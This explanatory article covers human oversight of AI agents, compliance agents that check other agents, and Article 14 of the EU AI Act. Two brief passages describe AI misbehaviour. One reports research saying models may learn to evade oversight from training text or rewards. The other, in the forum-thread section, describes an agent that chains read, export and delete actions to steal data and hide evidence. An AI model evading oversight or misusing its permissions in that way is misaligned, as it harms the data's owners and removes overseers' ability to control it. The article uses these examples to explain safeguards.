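# Human oversight and the limits of automated AI governance

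## Human oversight and AI compliance agents

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is people's ability to understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system while it is in use. Laws and company policies increasingly require it, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for "high-risk" systems, meaning those in uses or products that the Act regulates most strictly short of a ban. Companies have also begun to automate part of the checking. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps with software tools, without a person directing each one. A compliance agent is an AI agent that checks whether systems, transactions or people follow rules, and may block, report or correct violations.

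These two developments can conflict over a single action. Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent, while sorting out some late deliveries, is about to send a file of customer records to a courier company. A compliance agent has one second to allow or block the transfer. A privacy officer judging the same transfer would open the file, look up the contract with the courier and find out what the customers had agreed to, which might take ten minutes. (All the figures in this example are assumptions.) If the retailer sends a thousand such files a day, reviewing them would take about 167 hours, or 21 officers working full time. The retailer therefore has problems of both delay and volume, and solving one may not solve the other.

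### Where the person stands

With a human in the loop, an action does not take effect until a person takes part in it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate. The compliance agent may fetch the contract and recommend an answer, but the file stays where it is until the privacy officer releases it. The definition concerns only cause and effect, so an officer who clicks "release" after two seconds is as much in the loop as one who spends the full ten minutes.

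With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. In this setup, the file goes out once the compliance agent approves it, while the officer watches the day's transfers scroll past on a screen. The officer has almost no chance of stopping this file, but can stop later ones or cut off the customer-service agent's access. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can correct the braking as it happens, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. They count setting such limits in advance as a form of oversight too, which they call anticipatory.

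In after-the-fact review, a person checks all or a sample of the actions that have already taken effect. The officer reads yesterday's log and finds the transfer. By then the courier has the data, and the officer can ask for its deletion, inform the customers and tighten the rule for next time. The review is "after the fact" because the action has already taken effect, regardless of how long the wait was. If the retailer held every file until five o'clock and an officer checked the batch before it left, the review would come hours after the request but could still prevent harm.

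A gate and a switch can look identical on a screen. In both designs, a box might pop up for thirty seconds and ask the officer about a file transfer. If nobody answers, a gate holds the file, which puts the officer in the loop, while a switch lets it go, which puts the officer on the loop. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation levels places these designs on neighbouring steps, as though the switch merely had a little more automation.

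The phrase "human in the loop" means little until somebody specifies what the person can see and what happens without them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that developers and commentators often use it as vague reassurance, much as "greenwashing" uses environmental language. They also stress an older distinction between monitoring a system and acting on it, since a person may receive all the information about a system and still be unable to change what it does.

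*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a characteristic weakness in each arrangement for human oversight. Having people approve every decision gives the strongest control, but it is the slowest arrangement and turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy load. Monitoring preserves speed but relies on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. In a more distant role, "over the loop", people set objectives and review overall performance. This works at large scale, but people notice harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining these arrangements according to the stakes.

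### What a compliance agent does

The work has four steps: the agent reads a rule, gathers evidence, reaches a finding and acts on it.

A company might have a rule that customer data may go to a supplier only under a contract and only for the purpose for which the customer gave it. Before software can apply this rule, a person or another program must translate it into terms that match the company's records: kinds of data, permitted purposes and approved recipients. A privacy officer can decide whether a delivery survey is part of delivering a parcel when the case comes up, but a compliance agent will apply whatever answer it has, and if that answer is wrong, it will repeat the error many times a day.

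Evidence is hard to gather because whether an action is lawful often depends on what happened before it. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The monitor converts an agent's messages and calls to software tools into a sequence of events, labels them with the kind of data involved and the purpose, and then checks the sequence. A filter that checks one message at a time would pass the courier file as an ordinary delivery list, even if one of the customers had withdrawn permission an hour earlier.

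The compliance agent also has to know which systems exist. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) puts discovery first among the tasks of agent governance, since an agent may exist for only one task and may be unregistered. A control system that covers only registered agents misses the ones that don't follow the rules.

The finding is that the transfer complies, that it does not, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The check can err by letting a faulty case through (a miss) or by flagging a sound one (a false alarm). With the same evidence and method, a stricter threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms.

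A runtime check is an automated check made just before an AI agent carries out an action. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes a pipeline that intercepts each interaction, classifies its risk, enforces a decision to permit, deny, modify or escalate it, and records the whole chain in a log that shows any tampering. If an agent tries to send customer records to a courier, for example, the compliance agent might delete the dates of birth, which the courier does not need, and send the rest. Or it might pause the transfer and pass it to a person. The design aims to handle a standard interaction in under a tenth of a second, but the system has not yet been tested.

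Escalation considerably eases the conflict over the courier file. The one-second limit applies only to the compliance agent's first response, so if the delivery can wait, an officer can then take ten minutes to review the file. If the agent escalates 2% of the files, one officer can review all 20 each day in a little over three hours. But the agent chooses which files the officer sees, and anything it misses is among the other 980. When an action cannot wait, such as when the delay itself causes the harm, pausing it amounts to blocking it, and escalation doesn't help.

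### Who oversees which system

When a company uses a compliance agent to check its customer-service agent, the question "Who oversees the AI?" can refer to either one. The customer-service agent's transfers need checking, but the compliance agent can also misread a rule or lack a record, like any other software. If the company answers "the compliance agent," it has explained only how the customer-service agent is overseen.

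Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish a task layer, where an AI system does or assists with some piece of work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. In their hospital example, the task layer consists of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans and the radiologists who use its results. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses with the help of software that flags possible mistakes. The framework defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity, so the oversight layer must include people, but technology is optional.

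On this account, the retailer's compliance agent is oversight technology as long as it supports someone who monitors and can intervene. Without such a person, the retailer has an automated control, perhaps a good one, but no human oversight. The compliance agent is also an AI system, so its checking of transfers needs an oversight layer of its own. The privacy officer who works through the 20 escalated files is a reviewer, a person who decides individual cases, and that work oversees the customer-service agent. To oversee the compliance agent, someone has to look at files it passed, compare its verdicts with independent judgements and be able to switch it off. One person can do both jobs, but reviewing the escalated files is not enough to oversee the compliance agent.

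Gaube and colleagues further divide the oversight layer by what overseers are trying to change. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for trends across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders a model to be retrained because of patient reports.

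### The parts of governance

Checking individual actions is one part of governing AI. The courier example contains at least six, and a company could automate some and leave others to people.

| Function | In the courier example |
|---|---|
| Setting rules | The retailer decides which data may go to suppliers and for what purposes. |
| Classifying systems | It decides how risky the customer-service agent is and which rules apply to it. |
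| Checking cases | The compliance agent compares this file with those rules. |
| Enforcing | The compliance agent releases, edits or blocks the file, or an overseer suspends the customer-service agent. |
| Handling complaints | A customer whose details went to the wrong company asks for an explanation and a remedy. |
| Answering for the result | The retailer accounts for what happened to customers, a regulator or a court. |

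The four steps of a compliance agent fall mostly under checking and enforcing. Doing these well does not cover the rest of oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose AI agent manages her correspondence and declines unimportant meetings. Each refusal has a sensible reason, but over a week the refusals fall mainly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Checking each refusal separately would find no fault. The pattern is noticed when someone reviews the whole week or a student complains, and the head of the group owes that student an answer even if she took every reasonable precaution.

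Organisations have also found it hard to pass responsibility to a machine in practice. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated score that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument on the grounds that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

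### Three positions

Some argue that AI must govern AI because people are too slow. Holistic AI, which sells a platform for this purpose, makes the case most plainly in *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-governing-AI*. It argues that a person who approves an agent's actions either slows the agent until it is useless or rubber-stamps isolated moments of a continuous process, and that reviews of samples can overlook a catastrophic failure. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi argue from the speed of cyberattacks, citing an intrusion that spread between systems in 27 seconds, less time than a person needs to notice an alert, assess it and cut off access. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, similarly argue that regulatory oversight will have to move to real time and that supervisory AI will almost certainly carry it out. People would still have a role in governance. Holistic AI would have them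 set risk limits and escalation thresholds, turn legal requirements into enforceable policies, and review incidents.

Others insist that people must make, or at least approve, all consequential decisions. Jason Bloomberg, head of the advisory firm Intellyx, writes in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026) that companies should never let agents make decisions that directly affect the business. But he expects governance that depends on approval buttons to fail as the number of agents grows. He wants companies to start from the work people do and fit automation into it as an aid. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi support approval more directly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They recommend "action gating", which requires an agent to obtain explicit verification before it takes a consequential path. They propose it alongside breaks, training and planted errors,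 because they think that overseeing agents, as companies now design them, erodes the skills that overseers need.

The third view is that oversight should vary with risk. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, or the agent may ask at significant steps, ask only at critical ones such as a payment above a set amount, or act without asking, in which case people may audit it afterwards. IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale and recommends human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, also describes a range of human roles, from operating an AI tool to observing an AI that acts within agreed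 limits. For the regulator's own supervisory work, he favours the level just below this, where AI may prepare an action but a human supervisor authorises it.

Supporters of graded oversight use different criteria to set the level of oversight. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the World Economic Forum would match oversight to an agent's autonomy. IMDA's checkpoints depend instead on what a particular action could do. An agent with great freedom to plan but access only to public web pages would rank high on the first measure and low on the second.

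All three camps leave the rules to people, but they disagree about when a person should review an individual case such as the courier file. Holistic AI would have the privacy officer set the limits and study what went wrong. On the other two views, the officer should see the file if it is consequential or risky enough, and a transfer that nobody can fully undo plausibly qualifies. But with a thousand files a day, somebody has to set that threshold in advance, in terms a compliance agent can apply within a second. The sorting is then automated even where the approval is not, and a file that falls below the threshold never reaches the officer.

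## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which limits companies' freedom to decide which cases a person can look at. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as software that sorts CVs, credit scoring that can lead to someone being denied a loan, exam scoring, and safety components of products such as surgical robots. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, the requirement will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

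The retailer's customer-service agent would probably fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common kinds of agent by the EU rules they trigger. A customer-service agent mainly triggers transparency and data protection duties, and becomes high-risk if it takes part in credit or insurance decisions. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk from the start. The Act does not define "agent", and the two products may run on the same language model, but their legal status differs because companies use them for different purposes.

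Suppose an employer buys an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and sends out rejections. The company that develops the agent, or places it on the market under its own name, is the provider. The employer, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer.

### The five paragraphs

Article 14 mostly concerns the provider. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) can oversee them effectively during use. Because the duty covers the period of use, testing before release cannot replace oversight.

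Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The emphasis is on risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Someone who monitors the hiring agent only to protect the employer from bad hires does not fulfil this aim, because the applicants' right to equal treatment is the more relevant concern.

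Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Supporters of graded oversight disagree about whether to set the level by an agent's autonomy or by the harm an action could cause. The Act includes both but gives no formula for weighing them. The provider can build the measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

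Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do. The examples on the right are invented.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | For a person overseeing the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the agent handles career breaks badly, and noticing when it starts rejecting nearly everyone from one school |
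| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong | Remembering that a precise-looking score may still be mistaken |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 80 means a good candidate or only a better one than the others |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Inviting an applicant whom the agent has rejected |
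| (e) Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | Stopping all outgoing rejections without losing any applications |

The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a low-stakes system may need less. Point (b) is also weaker than it looks because it covers only whether people are aware of automation bias, not whether they resist it.

In its non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a way to test for actual resistance. The provider would build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In AESIA's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice and correct it. AESIA would restrict this mode to test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. The deployer would run the test before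 launch and again in training.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can cause someone to lose their liberty or their right to stay in a country. The rest of Article 14 still applies when the two-person check does not.

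### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires the employer, as deployer, to use the hiring agent according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the agent, keep its logs and suspend its use if it has reason to think the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

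*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers must design for oversight and specify oversight measures, but that nothing clearly obliges deployers to implement those measures. On its reading, Article 26 requires deployers to do little more than observe passively and assign competent staff, even though they are closest to what the system does.

The gap may be narrower than they suggest. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions. If the provider of the hiring agent specifies that a recruiter must review every rejection based on a career break, an employer that skips the review is not using the agent as instructed. But this holds only when the instructions are that precise. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the duty to monitor depends on what the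 instructions contain, so a provider that writes "monitor the system regularly" leaves the employer with a very light duty.

The 2026 amendment also softened the rule on AI literacy. All providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment did not change the separate competence requirement for overseers in Article 26.

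### Whether a person must approve every decision

A common reading of Article 14 requires a person to approve each decision of a high-risk system. AESIA comes close to this view. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when the volume of actions is high. In one of its two examples, a doctor validates each insulin dose before the patient takes it. In the other, a public official reviews families' aid applications one by one and sets the final amount.

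AESIA objects to "human on the loop" oversight because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. However, its guide defines the term as intervention after the action, which is closer to after-the-fact review. The objection is strong when a wrong insulin dose is discovered the next morning. It is weaker when a person watches a system live and can stop it before harm occurs, an arrangement the guide does not assess separately. AESIA also concedes that human involvement in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

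The wording of Article 14 does not support the common reading that it generally requires human approval before an AI system's output takes effect. Paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, and paragraph 4 requires that people be able to monitor the system, override its outputs and stop it. The word "reverse" in paragraph 4(d) makes sense only if some outputs have already taken effect. Paragraph 5 is the clearest evidence, because it prohibits action before human confirmation for only one kind of system. Paragraphs 1 to 4 contain no such ban, so paragraph 5 cannot be read as merely raising the number of required approvers from one to two.

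Baum and Laux argue that overseeing and approving are different roles. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and able to monitor a process and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. An overseer does not have to take part in every decision. A recruiter who approves each rejection without thinking is in the loop but provides no oversight. They conclude that a well-designed monitoring role may protect people better than the mere human involvement that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require.

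Baum and Laux propose their definition as clearer terminology and say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. The Act is less strict about separating the overseer from the decision-maker. Point (b) refers specifically to systems that provide recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons", so lawmakers clearly expected some overseers to work with systems where a person makes the final decision. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that this creates conflicts, since the recruiter would be checking a process they also help run. They suggest that someone independent should then review the overall pattern of decisions.

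Article 14 is best read as neither requiring human approval of every decision nor ruling it out. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that, outside biometric identification, the provider's risk assessment determines whether a person must step in before, during or after an action. That assessment may well lead to approval of every insulin dose, but it may not lead to approval every time software sets the order in which a recruiter sees 300 applications.

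### Whether an AI agent can be the overseer

An automated system cannot provide the human oversight that Article 14 requires. Paragraphs 1 and 4 refer to natural persons, and so does Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight.

An agent may still do much of the work around oversight. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Remy Wehrung expects companies to use compliance agents to record the context of each decision, note when a person could have intervened and check whether the legal conditions for oversight were met. (Posts on the forum are users' opinions, not the Commission's.) Mototsugu Shiraki agrees that such tools will spread but points out that, while an agent can verify that a recruiter reviewed a rejection, it cannot supply the recruiter's reasons later if nobody recorded them at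 the time.

It is harder to determine how much an agent can take over before the person's role becomes nominal. Point (d) of paragraph 4 covers the ability to override the system "in any particular situation", which includes decisions a compliance agent does not escalate. The overseer does not have to review all of these decisions, but a design that lets the overseer see only escalated cases would be difficult to reconcile with point (d) and with the duty in point (a) to enable people to detect unexpected performance.

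Setting limits in advance does not fully solve this problem either. Baum and Laux think this approach may still work for agents that act too fast for anyone to follow. They leave open whether a given case counts as human oversight, because that depends on whether the person is prepared and able to monitor and intervene. A manager who writes the hiring agent's rules and never checks on the agent again would not meet that condition.

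### When a compliance tool is itself high-risk

A compliance tool that is itself a high-risk system needs its own overseers under Article 14. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so the label "compliance" does not affect whether a tool is high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include those of some kinds of compliance tool but not others.

A tool that checks whether a provider's technical documents are complete does not match any use on the list. A tool that monitors employees' messages for breaches of company rules probably does, since the employment entry includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. A tool that checks the hiring agent is a borderline case. If it only reports missing log entries, it has little effect on who gets the job, but if it can block a rejection or change a ranking, it takes part in selecting applicants, which is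 a listed use.

Annex III classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A bank could therefore run a high-risk credit scorer next to a fraud detector that is not high-risk, although both may stop a customer from getting money. The exception applies only to the creditworthiness entry. Another entry covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so a tool that leads an authority to cut off a suspected fraudster's benefits could still be high-risk.

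Article 6(3) also exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, it improves the result of work that a person has already completed, it detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, or it prepares for an assessment. The condition on patterns suits some compliance tools. An employer might use software to review a year of hiring decisions and find that one recruiter rejects older applicants unusually often. That software can qualify for the exemption as long as it is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessments without proper human review.

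However, a system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or behaviour. A tool that scores each employee's likelihood of misconduct could not rely on the exemption in Article 6(3). The pattern-finding software above might also lose the exemption if it rates individual recruiters instead of only comparing sets of decisions.

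A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, and national authorities can request that document. The EU's amendment kept this duty and the duty to register the system in an EU database, but shortened the registration form.

Adding a human reviewer does not automatically take a system out of the high-risk class. According to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification make this explicit for cases where the reviewer cannot actually overturn the output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, concludes more broadly that a person's presence does not satisfy the Act unless that person can override the system.

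Many AI uses will remain hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an appliedAI Initiative study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The study dates from March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the final text, so the share may be different today. Because providers usually classify their own systems, a compliance tool whose classification is uncertain may go without a human overseer until an authority disagrees with the provider.

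### Agents that are hard to follow and to stop

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt consider Article 14(4) naive when applied to agents because the abilities it lists depend on a person being able to understand what the system is doing in real time and to halt or reverse it. They doubt that a person can do either with an agent, because it may act at superhuman speed and interact with other agents, and nobody understands very well how it reaches its decisions. Even the provider may not understand this if it built the agent on another company's model, since the Act's disclosure rules for model companies do not give the provider enough detail.

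They also doubt that people can reliably stop an agent or undo its actions. An emergency switch has to respond to certain events, and in new situations nobody may have anticipated the event that matters. Returning a system to an earlier state requires a safe state to return to, and there is none if the hiring agent has emailed a rejection and the applicant has accepted another job. They add that close oversight is expensive and undermines the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself.

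The argument about emergency switches is the weakest of these. It applies to automatic switches, whereas point (e) covers a stop button that a person can press for any reason, including one nobody foresaw. But the person still has to notice the problem in time, so the difficulty of understanding the agent remains.

Nannini and colleagues accept that agents are hard to control. A model may have learned to avoid oversight from examples in its training text, or because training rewarded it for doing so, and instructing it to behave will not reliably prevent this. They therefore want constraints outside the model. For example, an agent that summarises emails should have read-only access to the inbox, so that it cannot delete anything.

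On one interpretation, Article 14 does not require the same oversight for everything an AI agent does. The level depends on whether an action can be undone and on residual risk, the risk that remains after other safeguards. If a hiring agent puts an application in the wrong folder, someone can correct this later, so review after the fact may suffice. Emailing an outsider, making a payment or changing a live database may be irreversible. If the irreversible result would create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, a person must be able to step in before the agent acts, for instance through a confirmation prompt.

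The same type of action can also need different levels of oversight in different cases. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a credit score close to the cut-off between acceptance and refusal. Such a score needs closer oversight than one far from the cut-off, because an error is more likely to change the outcome.

One proposal is for software to trace which planned steps depend on one another, so that waiting for an approval doesn't hold up unrelated steps. If a recruiter has to approve a rejection, for example, the hiring agent can still arrange interviews with other applicants. Only the steps that depend on the rejection wait. Once the recruiter has decided, the software rechecks those steps against current information before they go ahead.

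This reply considerably reduces what a person has to follow in real time, but someone must still estimate the residual risk of each action correctly. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that no system can yet set the level of oversight case by case in this way. The approach can also miss harm that builds up from small steps, like the declined meetings that mainly affected students. Misfiled applications are easy to correct one at a time, but if they all come from applicants with foreign degrees, the jobs may be filled before anyone notices the pattern.

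A cruder rule avoids most of the estimating. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority, which is separate from AESIA, adopted a "rule of 2" for agents in February 2026. Without human oversight, an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action that affects people. The hiring agent would do all three, since it reads whatever applicants send, holds their personal data and rejects them. The authority based the rule on data protection law, but a provider could also use it as a first test under Article 14.

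The two papers disagree more about the legal implications than about agents themselves. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, which they treat as a reason not to put it on the market. Gardhouse and colleagues see the mismatch as evidence that the EU designed the Act for a different kind of technology and needs to change course. Article 14 is demanding but workable if providers can build useful agents that stay within traceable limits. If the usefulness of agents depends on the freedom that makes them untraceable, the article effectively bans their use for high-risk purposes, which its drafters probably did not intend.

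### Evidence for each action or for the whole system

Companies also disagree about how to prove that oversight exists. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 thread on the same Commission-hosted forum, starts from the claim that approving a model once is not enough for an agent. The opening post describes an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action looks harmless on its own, but together they can amount to stealing data and hiding the evidence. The post therefore calls for a runtime check on every consequential action, with a tamper-evident log and a measure of how uncertain each risk estimate is.

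Remy Wehrung, another participant in the thread, objects that the more important decision came earlier, when somebody gave one agent all three permissions, and says that person should have to justify the choice. He also warns that checking everything an agent does could become permanent suspicion, like reviewing every keystroke of every bank employee. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answers that banks do score every transaction and pass only a small fraction to people. He argues that without records of what the agent did, outsiders have to take the company's word that the permissions were reasonable. The two eventually agree that a company needs evidence both of why it granted the permissions and of what the agent did.

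The thread is a weak guide to the law. Its opening post describes Article 14 as a duty of deployers, but the article mainly covers how providers design and supply systems. The post also describes deployers justifying themselves to outside assessors, although biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that currently involve such assessors. Sirkkavaara promotes Vaara, an open-source tool that produces the records he recommends. The example of the three permissions does not quite show that companies need evidence for each action, because the actions look suspicious only as a sequence. A complete log would not help unless a person or a program examined the actions together.

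Article 14 does not explicitly require oversight of each action to be documented. Article 12 requires automatic logging of relevant events, and AESIA recommends that the log include both the action the system proposed and the one the responsible person took. For the hiring agent, such a log would show how often recruiters depart from its ranking.

Some facts disappear unless the system records them immediately. Discussing approval, Royce Priem gives the examples of what a clinician saw on the screen and whether they could still intervene. An employer might be able to prove that a recruiter clicked "override" at 10:04 but not that the rejection was still unsent then. Even a perfect record cannot show whether the recruiter was paying attention. Similarly, Bauer points out that regulators can observe that a company appointed and trained an overseer but cannot directly observe the overseer's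 ability. Tests with planted errors would provide better evidence of that ability than system logs or records of appointment and training.

### Who takes the blame

In a legal analysis of Article 14 cited by Nannini and colleagues, Fink warns that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures they could not realistically prevent. Fink also sees an inverse relationship between the intensity of oversight and other safeguards. A provider that can point to an attentive overseer has less reason to spend money on making the system accurate.

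Suppose a recruiter has ten seconds to review each rejection made by an AI hiring agent, and the agent turns out to have discriminated against women for months. The employer can point out that the recruiter had an override button and did not use it, but the pattern was not visible in any single case and the recruiter had no time to look for it.

AESIA's guide is inconsistent about who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. Its explanation of automation bias places final responsibility for a prediction or decision on the people who interact with the system. Elsewhere, it places responsibility on the people in charge at the provider and at the organisation using the system. The difference matters greatly to the recruiter with ten seconds per case, because the first statement makes the recruiter responsible for the outcome.

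The Act better supports the second statement. It places its duties on providers and deployers, and its penalties apply to these "operators", not to an employee who missed an error. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers authority and support, so an employer that allows ten seconds per case may itself be in breach. Article 14(2) also makes it difficult for a provider to substitute oversight for accuracy, because the provider must also meet the other requirements.

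None of this prevents an employer from disciplining the recruiter, and compensation for victims depends on other laws. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, as Bauer notes. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes producers strictly liable for damage from defective software, including AI. A person injured by a faulty insulin system would therefore not need to prove that the doctor or anyone else was careless.

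### Dates, standards and official guidance

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed it through the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

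The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26, but it may limit how they apply to products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people equally well, and it can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply in those cases. Machinery moves almost entirely to its own regulation, and the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to that regulation by 2 August 2028.

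If a provider lawfully places a hiring system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. An employer could therefore use such a system for years without Article 14 applying. This exemption may be less useful for agents, whose providers often replace the underlying model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

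The draft standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, is meant to turn Article 14 into technical specifications. Once the EU officially adopts such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft and had not reached public consultation. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. After the EU approved the postponement in June, Gardhouse and colleagues still gave the fourth quarter as the expected date.

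The international document ISO/IEC 42105 will also offer guidance on human oversight. Nannini and colleagues consider it a poor fit for groups of cooperating agents because it assumes a single system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer.

There is also little official guidance on agents. As of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published none, and the Commission's help desk for the Act described its thinking as "only preliminary". The consultation on the draft classification guidelines closed on 23 June 2026. The amendment provides for further guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which would cover the human oversight duties of both providers and deployers. AESIA's guide dates from December 2025, before the amendment, and the agency has said it will update it.

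## AI agents that check compliance with AI rules

Companies have no official test of whether a system meets Article 14 of the EU AI Act until the European standard on human oversight is finished, but developers have built software that does part of the checking. Some tools compare a company's documents or code with the Act and report what is missing. Others check the actions of AI agents at runtime.

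### Finding gaps in documents and code

Compliance officers often start with a questionnaire that asks, for example, how long a team keeps its logs and who can stop the AI system. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao et al., 2026) describes a tool that uses the answers to identify exactly what is missing. The tool, developed at the travel technology company Amadeus, sorts gaps into 20 types, of which four concern accuracy, six robustness, five logging and five human oversight. One oversight gap is that overseers lack information about the system's limits. The types are narrow because similar problems can need different repairs. A team that measures accuracy but has set no minimum score needs to write one down, while a team that never measures accuracy after launch has to build a monitoring system.

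The tool first searches each answer for phrases that indicate whether a safeguard exists. A phrase such as "partially" or "roadmap" counts against an otherwise positive answer because it suggests that the safeguard is incomplete. If no rule applies and the answer is ambiguous, a language model must assign it one of the listed types. The model then reads all the answers together and removes a gap if another answer clearly shows that the safeguard is in place.

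In the second stage, the tool picks corrective actions from a catalogue. Each action gains points for matching the wording of the gap (weight 0.55) and suiting the kind of AI system (0.25), and loses points for the effort it takes (0.20). The language model adapts the five highest-scoring actions to the company's situation and puts them in order, but cannot add or remove any.

Driouich and colleagues tested the tool on 41 questionnaire items about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. The published rates imply that the tool found 32 of these and raised eight false alarms. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, found 24 and raised 29 false alarms when given the same list of types and a few examples. The tool scored 0.831 and GPT-4o 0.533 on F1, the usual summary measure, which combines the share of real gaps found with the share of reported gaps that are real.

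The tool scored 1.00 on log retention, where it only has to compare a stated period with the legal minimum of six months. It scored 0.68 on whether overseers are competent and well informed, because the evidence varies greatly between, say, airport security and a chatbot. The test is small, and its oversight gaps came from only two of the nine systems. About 87% of the repairs in the top five were relevant, but together they covered only 28% of the actions experts listed.

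More seriously, the tool does not check whether the answers are true. If a manager writes that the company keeps logs for a year but the server deletes them after a month, the tool will report no gap. Driouich and colleagues present it as support for expert review, not a replacement for it.

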